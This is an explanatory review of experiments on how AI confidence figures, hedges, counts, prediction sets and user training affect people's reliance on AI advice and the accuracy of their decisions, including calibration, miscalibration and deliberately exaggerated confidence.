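People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement marked 100% than on one marked 50%. In the second stage, seeing the AI's probability cut the average time per statement from 48 seconds to 45. It also reduced the share of statements for which people used outside sources from 69% to 63%.

Participants did less checking when the AI was confident. The researchers estimate that this hardly changed the quality of people's own evidence overall, though it fell noticeably on statements that the AI confidently marked as false. Checking less when the AI is probably right is sensible, provided that the person then agrees with it, but these participants still overruled the AI too often.

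### Using the figure to divide the work

Since people did worse than the AI when it was confident and better when it was unsure, Agarwal and colleagues let each handle the cases that suited them. If x is the AI's probability that a statement is true, the AI alone is right with probability x when it answers "true" and 1 − x when it answers "false". Write V(x) for the chance that a person who sees x gets the statement right. The AI should then answer by itself whenever:

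max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

This curve, V(x), is enough to predict how well many different arrangements will work, assuming people respond only to the probability they see, whatever the rule for dividing up the cases. The researchers measured the curve in the first stage and used it to predict accuracy in the second. Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the actual accuracy.

The best arrangement had the AI answer all statements where its confidence was high (a figure below 33% or above 69%) and left the rest to people, who still saw the figure. It reached 74.9%, 1.6 points above the AI alone and 2.6 points above people who saw the figure on every statement. It also cut the average time people spent per statement by more than half.

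Hiding the figure from the people who judged the uncertain cases made almost no difference (74.7%). A probability between 33% and 69% shows little more than that the AI's prediction is uncertain. In this task, the confidence figure was most useful for deciding who should answer, and showing it to people added almost nothing.

In an image-classification experiment summarized by Vaccaro and colleagues, Hemmer and colleagues also improved accuracy by dividing the work between people and a model. The model classified an image when its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted a person would have, and passed the other images to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone.

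Dividing the work this way requires calibrated confidence scores. Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate the AI's scores because they had labels for tens of thousands of similar statements, but few chatbot makers have comparable labels for the questions their users ask. The rule also treats all errors as equally serious. A person might rightly insist on checking a drug dose marked 95%, and many people will want a human to make certain decisions even if those decisions are somewhat less accurate.

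As AI improves, people have less to add. Agarwal and colleagues combined the curve from their experiment with new scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, which correctly judged 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. If people saw the model's confidence figure and made every decision, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0%. With the best division of work between people and the model, people would still judge 13.9% of the statements, but accuracy would reach only 86.7%.

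These predictions assume that people would treat a confidence figure from the newer model exactly as they treated GPT-4o's. The researchers also checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that the official label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. The direction of the prediction is still plausible, because when an AI is far more accurate than its users, a display that invites them to overrule it has to be very good at marking the AI's errors just to avoid lowering accuracy.

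### Accuracy with and without a display

Few experiments test whether people make more correct decisions when they see an AI's answer with its confidence than when they see the answer alone. Some recent studies have no answer-only group. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's fact-checks or do more research, and showed all of them a certainty figure. Most participants found the underlying documents more useful than anything else on the screen, whether or not the AI was certain. Other studies, such as the experiment with screenshots about snake plants and labetalol, measured people's impressions of a reply instead of their decisions.

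The following table includes hedges and highlighting as well as numeric scores. Where it gives two percentages, the first is for people who saw no display.

| Experiment | Display | Task | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | "N times out of 10" | Guessing incomes | Higher when the AI was confident | No clear change |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, best AI | Shades of green | Distorted pictures | Odds of changing answer down 30% | Odds of being right up 14% |
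| The same, middle AI | Shades of green | Distorted pictures | Odds of changing answer up 41% | No clear change |
| The same, worst AI | Shades of green | Distorted pictures | Odds of changing answer up 56% | Odds of being right down 23% |
| Kim and colleagues | "I'm not sure, but..." | Medical questions | Agreement 80.9% to 74.8% | 63.9% to 72.8% |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Red on doubtful numbers | Choosing a car when the AI tended to be wrong | More follow-up questions | 26% to 53% |
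| Villavicencio and colleagues | One score | Medical questions | No clear change | No clear change (65.7% to 61.7%) |
| The same | Red on improbable words | Medical questions | Agreement 67.4% to 73.0% | No clear change (65.7% to 64.8%) |

Reliance changed in most rows, rising in some and falling in others. Accuracy clearly rose in three rows and clearly fell in one. The three gains have different explanations.

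In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the hedges appeared at random and helped by making people warier of an AI that was wrong half the time. The gain is therefore stronger evidence that confidence displays change how much people rely on an AI than that they help people judge when to rely on it.

The car buyers used the display to find errors, as the optimist predicts, and their choices improved far more than in any other row. But the researchers had given them an unusually good signal and an easy way to check it.

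The best image classifier is therefore the only case in which an AI's ordinary confidence scores clearly raised accuracy. The gain was small, and some of it may have come from seeing the AI's other guesses. Most of these experiments could not have detected an improvement of 2 or 3 points, so they don't show that displays never work. Still, on this evidence, designers should expect a confidence display to change how much people rely on the AI, but not to make their decisions more accurate unless the circumstances are favorable.

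### When a gain is possible

People can do better than always following the AI only if they are sometimes right when it is wrong. In the notation used earlier, someone who always follows the AI is right in a share c + a of cases, and someone who always picks the better answer is right in c + a + b. A display can therefore raise accuracy above the AI's by at most b, the share of cases in which only the person is right. In practice the possible gain is smaller. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best possible combination of the AI's figures with people's own estimates would have been right 75.3% of the time, just 2 percentage points more than the AI alone.

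The signal also has to separate right from wrong answers among the cases in dispute, which a good overall AUROC does not guarantee. For example, an AI might answer 70 easy questions correctly, showing 99% confidence on each, and get half of 30 hard questions right, showing 50% on each. Its AUROC would be about 0.91, which is excellent. But if the user can answer the easy questions too, they will disagree with the AI only on the hard ones, where the display always shows 50% and so can't help them choose. Researchers who want to predict whether a display will help should therefore measure its AUROC on the cases where people and the AI disagree.

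When a display flags a doubtful answer, the user needs a better way to find the right one, so the warning is more useful beside a reliable source or a pharmacist's phone number. The participants who guessed incomes had only their own judgment, which was no better than the AI's. The car buyers could get the right measurement by asking another question. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people could search the web, but this seldom led them to the right answer on the hard questions.

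Users also have to weigh the figure properly against their own evidence. The fact-checkers understood the AI's probability and gave it nearly the right weight, but they lost accuracy because they overrated their own evidence. Presenting the percentage better would do little to correct that. Feedback on their own accuracy might help more by showing them how often they are wrong when they feel certain.

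These conditions apply when the user is choosing between two answers. The road managers instead had to choose between paying for a precaution and taking a risk, and a calibrated probability can improve that decision even for someone with no opinion about the weather. Many chatbot users are in a similar position. Someone who asks whether a drug is causing their headaches may have no answer of their own, but still has to decide whether to call the pharmacist. If a calibrated 60% led them to call and a calibrated 99% let them skip the call, an experiment that only counts correct answers would not measure that benefit.

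## Can people cope with confidence figures that are wrong?

Someone deciding whether to call a pharmacist may see a confidence figure that is too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right only 79% of the time. Users could still decide well if they noticed the gap and allowed for it.

A sensible rule for using confidence figures can still lead to mistakes when the figures are wrong. Suppose someone acts on replies marked 85% or more and checks the rest. If the model shows 90% on replies that are right only 75% of the time, this person will act on many wrong replies they would have wanted to check (over-reliance). If it shows 70% on replies that are right 90% of the time, they may set aside correct replies they would have gladly accepted (under-reliance).

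Confidence figures that are too high or too low don't necessarily make people's decisions less accurate. Figures that are too high should lead people to accept more of the AI's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones, and figures that are too low should lead them to reject more of both.

### Labels that match and labels that mislead

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered alone, then saw a suggestion labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The suggestions came from a script presented as an AI, which gave the right answer to half of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people without help had solved about 26%.

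On eight puzzles the label matched the suggestion, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven it didn't match, and on the other five the confidence was medium. The suggestions raised accuracy by 20 percentage points where the label matched and by 2 points where it didn't.

People largely followed the label. When it wrongly showed low confidence in a correct suggestion, people who had started with a wrong answer rejected the suggestion about six times as often as they accepted it. When it showed high confidence, they accepted the suggestion about twice as often as they rejected it. Misplaced high confidence also made people more likely to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

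The 18-point gap overstates the value of calibration, because Fregosi and colleagues applied the word "calibrated" to single answers. In a system that is calibrated in the usual sense, one in five answers marked 80% is wrong, and they would have counted each of those wrong answers as miscalibrated. Their matched puzzles had perfect discrimination, with every right suggestion labeled high confidence and every wrong one low, and their mismatched puzzles reversed those labels. Real displays fall somewhere between these two extremes.

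The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone solved in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Because the sets were mixed together, with eight labels pointing the right way and seven the wrong way, participants had no pattern to learn.

### Ten points too high or too low

An older paper, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), tested something closer to ordinary miscalibration. In its experiment, 126 people identified whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. People working alone were right about 65% of the time.

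| AI's average confidence | Switched to its answer when it was right | Switched to its answer when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 16.7% | 29.6% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matched) | 27.0% | 28.2% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26.8% | 41.3% | 7.2 points |

(The switching rates appear to count all photos, including those where the person had already chosen the AI's answer and had nothing to switch to.)

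Confidence figures that were only 10 points too high or too low removed about two-fifths of the benefit of having an AI. However, higher figures should have made people switch more often to right answers as well as wrong ones, and only switches to wrong answers increased. The figures varied by up to 15 points from photo to photo, so chance differences between those shown with right and wrong answers may have contributed to this pattern.

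Most people thought the confidence figures were about right. After ten practice photos without feedback, 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognized it as underconfident, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognized it as overconfident. Even feedback would have given them little to go on, because the overconfident AI missed three of the ten photos, one more than its 80% confidence figure implied.

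Li and colleagues then told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on the practice photos. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly, but their decisions hardly improved. With the overconfident AI, people switched to fewer wrong answers (31.6%, down from 41.3%) but also to fewer right ones (19.6%, down from 26.8%). The gain in accuracy was 8.0 points instead of 7.2, a difference that chance could explain.

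The warning gave the direction of the error but not its size. Its example was an AI that showed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time. That gap was twice as large as the real one, so anyone who took the example literally would have corrected too much. Overcorrection can't explain why the group with the underconfident AI trusted its answers less when they had good reason to trust them more. The researchers suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague and take a lack of confidence for a lack of skill.

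### After a run of confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had earlier measured how long the effect of wrong confidence figures lasts. Their participants saw 60 AI answers to made-up questions, so nobody could know the correct answers. For each one, participants used the AI's stated confidence to judge whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the result.

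After ten ordinary questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row with confidence figures between 70% and 100%. The figures then returned to normal for the last 45 questions. This group bet about 5 cents a question on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such run. It earned 4.0 cents a question afterward, compared with 5.2 in the other group. A run of five right answers with very low confidence figures reduced bets less, but still cut earnings to 4.2 cents a question.

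Some caution was reasonable, since five confident mistakes in a row suggest that the system has broken. But the system had recovered, and people's caution cost them money because they were slow to believe it. In a version with nine confident mistakes, people judged 72% of the answers correctly up to the 40th question and 84% after it, yet their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that mistrust carried over from one kind of question to another. When the AI's confident mistakes were all on mathematics questions or all on trivia, people bet less on the other kind too, though the drop was smaller.

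### Learning a distorted scale

Figures that are consistently wrong in the same way should be easier to correct for than a sudden lapse. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people, who each completed 50 trials. On each trial, participants watched colored dots for one second and saw which color the AI had picked as the most numerous, along with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. They earned one cent for each correct judgment.

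The colors actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was "right" half of the time in all four groups, which differed only in how confidence related to accuracy:

| Scale | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
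| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with the overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as those with the standard one. People with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but in the last ten trials they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

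These are impressive gains for a session of about nine minutes, but the scales were unusually easy to learn. All except the reversed one had an AUROC above 0.99, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for most of the real signals that Yona and colleagues collected. Judging from how the researchers generated the scores, the overconfident AI was right about 95% of the time when it showed 80%, but only about 26% of the time when it showed 70%. People mainly had to find the cutoff between reliable and unreliable scores. Real confidence scores have no such sharp cutoff, so users learn much less from each outcome.

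### A formula for how people read confidence

Li and Steyvers describe a person's reading of the display with a formula in log-odds, where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)):

logit(perceived accuracy) = b + w · logit(displayed confidence)

The number b is baseline trust, and raising it makes every figure look more reliable. The number w is sensitivity to the display. When w = 1 and b = 0, the person takes every figure at face value. When w = 0, they ignore the display, and when w is negative, they treat higher confidence figures as less reliable.

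On average, people started with estimated values of b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. With these values, a person reads a displayed 90% (logit 2.20) as 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12 in log-odds, or about 89%. They read a displayed 50% (logit zero) as 0.60 in log-odds, or about 65%, and a displayed 10% as about 29%.

So newcomers took high figures roughly at face value but read low ones as much higher than stated. By the same formula, they would read 30% as about 50%, which may help explain why the low-confidence displays tested by Warren and colleagues, some of which showed 30%, did so little to lower people's opinion of a reply. Individuals varied widely, however. The standard deviation of the starting w was 1.8, so many people must have begun far from the average of 0.69. The researchers also inferred these values from decisions and never asked anyone what a figure meant.

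After each trial, the person compares the outcome with what they expected. Write g for the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong), v for the perceived accuracy and c for the displayed confidence. The updates are:

b ← b + α_b · (g − v)

w ← w + α_w · (g − v) · logit(c)

The learning rates α_b and α_w determine how much one surprise changes b and w, and they can differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose an average newcomer sees a wrong answer marked 90%. They had given it a 0.89 chance of being right, so the error is −0.89. With the rates estimated for wrong answers in the overconfident group (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and w from 0.69 to 0.59. The person now trusts answers less at every level of confidence, reading 90% as about 82% instead of 89%, and 50% as about 55% instead of 65%.

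A wrong answer marked 50% would also lower b, but it would leave w unchanged because the logit of 50% is zero. People can learn how much the scale matters only from figures well above or below 50%.

Over 50 trials, w, the weight people gave to the AI's displayed confidence, rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the standard, overconfident and underconfident groups. Baseline trust rose to 2.5 with the underconfident AI and fell to −1.9 with the overconfident one, which corrected for the bias in each case. At those values, someone in the overconfident group would read a displayed 50% as about 13% and a displayed 80% as about 88%. The model's predictions matched 75% of people's judgments.

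### When high confidence means "wrong"

The reversed scale was much harder. On average w fell from 0.59 to −1.2, so people did start to read the figures backwards, but 44% of this group still got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right. Fewer than 15% of each other group did that badly.

People who failed to learn ended with an average w of 0.01, while the learners reached −2.15. Those who failed had apparently stopped using the confidence figure, so it didn't mislead them, but they were left guessing. After the AI's mistakes, the learning rate for w was 0.50 among learners and 0.015 among the others. These differences partly follow from the grouping, since the researchers had sorted people by how well they learned.

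A user who misreads a confidence display can end up with a reversed scale. Someone who thinks a longer red bar means more confidence, when it means less, faces the same task as this group. The experiment suggests many such people wouldn't work out their mistake even after 50 immediate corrections.

### Learning in daily use

Chatbot users rarely learn right away that a reply was wrong, and the replies they check are a biased sample. Someone who checks mostly low-confidence replies learns little about how often the high-confidence ones are wrong.

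Users would also need to check many replies. If replies marked 90% were right only 80% of the time, a user would have to check about 85 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference statistically. Participants in the dot experiment learned faster because their scales were distorted far more and separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

A single correction may not fit every question, either. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that overconfidence rises with difficulty, because confidence falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder. Someone who had learned to take 5 points off the confidence figure on easy questions would take off too little on hard ones.

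What users have learned can also go out of date. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that when a company updates its model, both answer quality and calibration may change. The display can look the same afterward, and if calibration has changed, users who keep applying their old correction would introduce a new error. If the update improved the figures, the betting game suggests that users might be slow to give up their mistrust.

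Li and Steyvers point out that participants in their experiment couldn't make predictions of their own, whereas chatbot users can often check a reply against what they know or look it up. This should help users notice when a confidence figure is far too high, at least on a familiar subject.

A company can correct a steady bias more easily than its users can. If it has enough labeled answers to the kinds of questions people ask, it can estimate b and w from them and adjust every figure before anyone sees it. The experiment is therefore weak support for leaving the correction to users, although it does show that people can change how they first interpret the figures.

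### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested whether people make better decisions when an AI appears more confident than it is. Participants judged which of two periods a painting came from, which of two cities a photo showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or how much someone in census data earned. They marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. They got no feedback on individual questions.

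The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. People changed their response after only about half of the advice. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict when people would respond and by how much, then searched for the distortion that would most improve the predicted final answers. The distortion had this form:

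log-odds shown = α · (original log-odds) + β

Both sides refer to the answer the AI recommends, so the recommendation never changes. The number α stretches the scale and β sets a minimum. With β = 1, for example, the display would never show less than 73%. The best distortion had a large β, so the display showed fairly high confidence even for doubtful advice.

In the test with new American participants, 50 for each task, exaggerating the confidence figures raised participants' accuracy and confidence on nearly all of the tasks. British participants' final accuracy was 5.2 points higher overall with the exaggerated figures than with the original ones, with gains of 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

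The main reason is probably that the AI was much more accurate than the people. It was right about 90% of the paintings, and people alone were right about 64%. If exaggeration raised acceptance of all answers by 10 points, that alone would add about 2.6 points of accuracy. On the sarcasm task, where the AI was right 78% of the time and people 73%, it would add only about half a point. Vodrahalli and colleagues did find larger gains on the two tasks where the advice was more accurate.

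This also helps explain why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who found that overconfidence did harm. In that experiment, the AI was only 5 points more accurate than people alone, so people had little to gain from accepting more of its answers.

Exaggeration can also offset a known bias. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave their own evidence too much weight. In the earlier example, this bias led a person to answer "false" where an ideal reader shown the same 80% would have answered "true". Suppose the display exaggerated the AI's confidence by squaring its odds, turning 4 to 1 into 16 to 1, or 94%. With the same exponents as before, the person's final odds would be 16^0.8 × (3/7)^1.6, about 2.4 to 1, and they would answer "true", as an ideal reader would if shown the accurate 80%.

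### The objection to exaggeration

That calculation works only while the user believes the 94%. People in the dot experiment learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials, and chatbot users who found out that a company was inflating its figures might discount them at once. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's responses stay the same over time. Dhuliawala and colleagues, who found that confident mistakes damage trust for a long time, cite that assumption as a reason their finding doesn't contradict the benefits of exaggeration in a short experiment.

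Exaggerated confidence figures also mislead people who need them for something other than choosing between two answers. For example, someone who would call a pharmacist at 80% but not at 94% will skip the call if the display shows 94% when the correct figure is 80%.

Fregosi and colleagues accept that distortion may be a useful nudge in simple settings, but warn that it could worsen both over-reliance and under-reliance in demanding or high-stakes ones. Their evidence for this is indirect, since they tested reversed labels rather than uniformly inflated ones. Li and colleagues warn that a company that profits when users follow its advice could inflate confidence, and most participants in their first experiment didn't notice a shift of 10 points.

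Zou, the paper's senior author, said in Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* that uncalibrated AI "ends up being more beneficial for the human user". But in the paper, Zou and coauthors concede that the AI can mislead people and describe the method as currently unsuitable for practical use. Their stated aim is to show that designers should take account of how people respond to confidence.

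Designers can adjust an AI's confidence figures to take account of people's own judgment without giving up calibration. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play an online card game with an AI whose confidence fitted the players' own confidence to varying degrees. People tended to make better decisions when the fit was closer. The researchers also calibrated the AI's figures separately for cases in which players felt more or less sure of themselves, which improved both the fit and the decisions. When unsure players saw a figure of 80%, the AI was then right in about 80% of those cases. A designer using this method in a chatbot would have to ask users how sure they are before showing them the figure, and would need to know the right answers to many of their questions.

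## Which changes to a display help people use it?

A company can change how it presents confidence figures, or what users do before seeing them, without changing the figures themselves. Showing counts instead of percentages seems to make the figures easier to use, but experiments so far show no clear gain in accuracy. Asking for the user's answer before showing the AI's can reduce over-reliance but may increase under-reliance. Prediction sets, guidance on what the AI does well, and training users to judge their own answers have each raised accuracy in at least one controlled experiment, though not always for the reason their designers intended.

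### Counts in place of percentages

A count such as "right in 180 of 200 similar cases" includes the reference class that "90%" alone leaves out. Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of adding such a count in a study of 86 people, who imagined living in a retirement village where an AI predicts each resident's risk of heart disease. Participants made their own guess, read the AI's prediction with a short explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to accept the prediction. They then saw a confidence figure and rated the prediction again. One group saw only a percentage, a second saw the percentage with a count of past successes among "residents like you", and a third saw both versions, one after the other.

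A figure of 90% raised acceptance and a figure of 65% lowered it, with or without the count. The third group strongly preferred the count, choosing it 90 times out of 116 when asked which version would help them make a better decision. They chose the percentage alone 10 times.

The count also seemed to make the third group accept more predictions at both 90% and 65%. Compared with no figure, 90% alone raised their ratings by 0.41 points, and 90% with the count raised them by 0.64. A figure of 65% lowered them by 0.69 points alone and by 0.33 with the count. It looks more as if people became more accepting in general than as if they got better at telling which predictions to accept. But chance could explain this, and the count always came second. Zukerman and Maruf did not measure whether people accepted the right predictions.

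Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people, mostly young and well educated, to judge whether 15 photos of skin lesions showed cancer. Participants first judged each photo without help, then saw the answer of an AI that was right on 12 of the 15. Some saw no confidence figure with the answer, while others saw an uncalibrated percentage, a calibrated percentage or a count based on the calibrated percentage.

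Only people who saw the count switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI was more confident. Switching had no detectable relation to confidence among people who saw either percentage. But the count didn't reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and contradicted people's first answer, they switched to its answer 12 times out of 21 with the count and 8 times out of 18 with no figure, a difference that chance could explain. One of the AI's mistakes was a missed cancer with an uncalibrated confidence of 94%, so paying closer attention to confidence could only make that mistake more persuasive.

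The wording of the count may also have exaggerated the AI's doubts. For a confidence of 72%, people read that in 100 samples like this one, the AI would predict 72 to be benign and 51 of those would actually be benign. The second number is roughly 72% of 72, so it falls faster than confidence does, from 81 at a confidence of 90% to 36 at 60%. People may have responded to this wider gap between high and low confidence rather than to the use of counts, so a plain "72 out of 100" might not have had the same effect. With only about a dozen people per display, the result needs a larger test.

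In the older income-guessing experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, showing the AI's confidence as a count out of ten also made people follow the AI more when its confidence was high, again without a clear gain in accuracy.

### The spread of possible outcomes

When the answer is a quantity, a display can show the range of values it might take. Suppose an app predicts that a bus will come in eight minutes. It could draw 20 dots along a timeline, each standing for a 1-in-20 chance that the bus arrives at about that moment. If two dots fall before the five-minute mark, someone who needs five minutes to reach the stop can count them and see that they have about a 10% chance of missing the bus. They can leave earlier if they are on their way to a job interview.

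In Joslyn and LeClerc's road-salting experiments, people made better decisions when they saw the uncertainty in a temperature forecast. The evidence that showing uncertainty helps people use AI advice is weaker. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) note in *Are You Really Sure?* that researchers have tried several ways of presenting AI confidence, including violin plots, which are wider where an outcome is more likely. These displays have not consistently improved reliance or accuracy.

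Many chatbot answers, such as "Vitamin K", are not quantities, so a display cannot show a range for them. The nearest equivalent is a list of the answers that could be right, such as "Vitamin K" and "Vitamin E".

### How a prediction set works

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that includes the right one at a rate the designer chooses, such as 80% of the time. The list is longer when the model is less confident. Designers usually build these sets with conformal prediction, which requires a fixed set of answers to choose from and some past questions with known right answers.

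The simplest version gives each possible answer a score:

score = 1 − (the probability the model gave that answer)

A high score means that the model found the answer unlikely. The designer calculates the score of the right answer to each of n past questions and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. If α is the share of misses the designer will allow, the cut-off is the score in this position, rounded up to a whole number:

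position = (n + 1) · (1 − α)

Suppose the model gave the right answers to nine past questions probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. Each score is one minus the probability, so the sorted scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90. For an 80% rate, α is 0.2 and the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.65. The prediction set for a new question includes every answer that scores 0.65 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.35.

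If the model gives "Vitamin K" a probability of 0.50, "Vitamin E" 0.38 and "Vitamin C" 0.12, the set is "Vitamin K or vitamin E". If it gives "Vitamin K" 0.90, the set contains only that answer.

The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the new question is of the same kind as the nine old ones, its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. It therefore has an 8-in-10 chance of ranking in the first eight, which means it scores at or below the old eighth score and is included in the set. The 80% is an average over all questions, so sets with several answers could contain the right one less often. The guarantee can also fail if users ask different kinds of questions from those the designer tested.

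### Do prediction sets improve decisions?

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment with 450 people, 50 for each combination of task and display. Participants named objects in photos shown for about a fifth of a second, picked the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. Some worked without help, some always saw the AI's three most likely answers, and the rest saw a prediction set that varied in size. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often.

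The table gives the advantage of prediction sets as Cohen's d, which is the difference in average accuracy between two groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Task | Average size of set | Advantage over no help | Advantage over three answers | AI's top answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

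All of these advantages were statistically significant. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with prediction sets, which vary in length, and 55.4% of the time with a fixed list of three answers. This is good evidence that lists of varying length work better.

No participants saw a confidence percentage, so the experiment does not show that prediction sets work better than one. No participants saw the AI's top answer by itself either, and on the emotion and name tasks, people with prediction sets were less accurate than that answer alone. Sets helped most when they contained a single answer. The benefit may therefore have come largely from showing people the AI's best answer when its confidence was high, which a simpler display could also do.

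*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared three AI displays with no AI help. Each of 600 Americans labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. A quarter of the participants had no help. The others saw the AI's top answer with a percentage, its top ten answers with percentages, or a prediction set.

On easy images, people did no better with prediction sets than with the other two displays, and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage on images that the researchers had distorted with blur, frost or snow, which the AI had not learned to handle. For the hardest of these, the sets included the right label for nine images in ten, compared with only two in ten for the top ten answers. But those sets averaged about 91 labels for the reader to search. People took slightly longer with sets or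 ten answers than with one answer or none.

A set also leaves out information that a percentage provides. "Vitamin K or vitamin E" doesn't show that the model rated K more likely, so a user who leans toward E can't weigh that hunch against the model's estimate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined. Someone could choose freely within the set, treat a long set as a warning, or ignore the set when it omits their own favorite, and each approach will suit some situations better than others.

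### Teaching people about the AI

Another remedy is to tell users where the AI tends to do better or worse than people. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn tested this in a preregistered experiment, *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (2025). Showing the AI's uncertainty did not improve performance compared with showing only its recommendations. When the researchers added guidance about the abilities of people and the AI, participants were more often right to rely on their own judgment, and their overall performance improved "to some extent".

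Guidance on where people do better or worse than the AI helps users compare their own judgment with the AI's, which they can't do from a confidence figure alone. Someone who has learned that people usually beat the AI on blurred photos has a reason to overrule it on those. Such guidance is hard to write for general-purpose chatbots, because they answer questions on every subject and their strengths change with each update.

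A more specific version shows the AI's record on similar cases. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a second, simpler model to find where their AI went wrong. This model sorted people into groups, and the display showed the share of the relevant group that the AI had judged correctly. After ten practice cases, 272 Americans guessed from census data whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants learned the right answer after each guess.

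| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The same, after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The AI's answer with its confidence | 82.5% |
| The AI's answer with its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

People who saw only the AI's answers and its overall accuracy had about 31% higher odds of agreeing with it than people who saw only the answers, but their decisions were hardly any more accurate.

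The confidence figure produced a larger gain, with accuracy 3.5 points higher than with the AI's answer alone. Judging from the spread of scores, that gain is about twice its standard error, which is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce. Accuracy was 2.5 points higher with the record on similar people, a gain that chance could more easily explain, so there is no sign that the record works better than an ordinary confidence figure.

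Participants used both figures to pick out errors. When the AI was wrong, they followed it less often than the answer-only group did if the figure was low, but more often if the figure was high. How much such a display helps therefore depends on what share of the AI's errors have low figures. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that exactly half of the AI's eight errors did, and another system might give low figures to a smaller share of its errors.

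### Teaching people about themselves

In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checkers lost more accuracy by overrating their own evidence than by misjudging the AI's. Ma, Shi and colleagues tried to correct people's confidence in themselves. In their first test of remedies, 241 people guessed incomes without an AI and rated their confidence. One group had to explain why each guess might be wrong, a second could bet on its guesses, a third had first practiced on 20 cases with feedback, and a control group did none of these.

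Explaining why a guess might be wrong, practicing with feedback, and betting all made people more accurate than the control group. Explanation and feedback also improved how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, while betting did not detectably improve it. The control group had the worst match, yet it was surer that its confidence was appropriate than either the explanation or feedback group. People who most need this kind of training may therefore see little reason to ask for it.

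The researchers then gave 117 people an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. About half had first practiced with feedback after each guess on whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. At the end of practice, they saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

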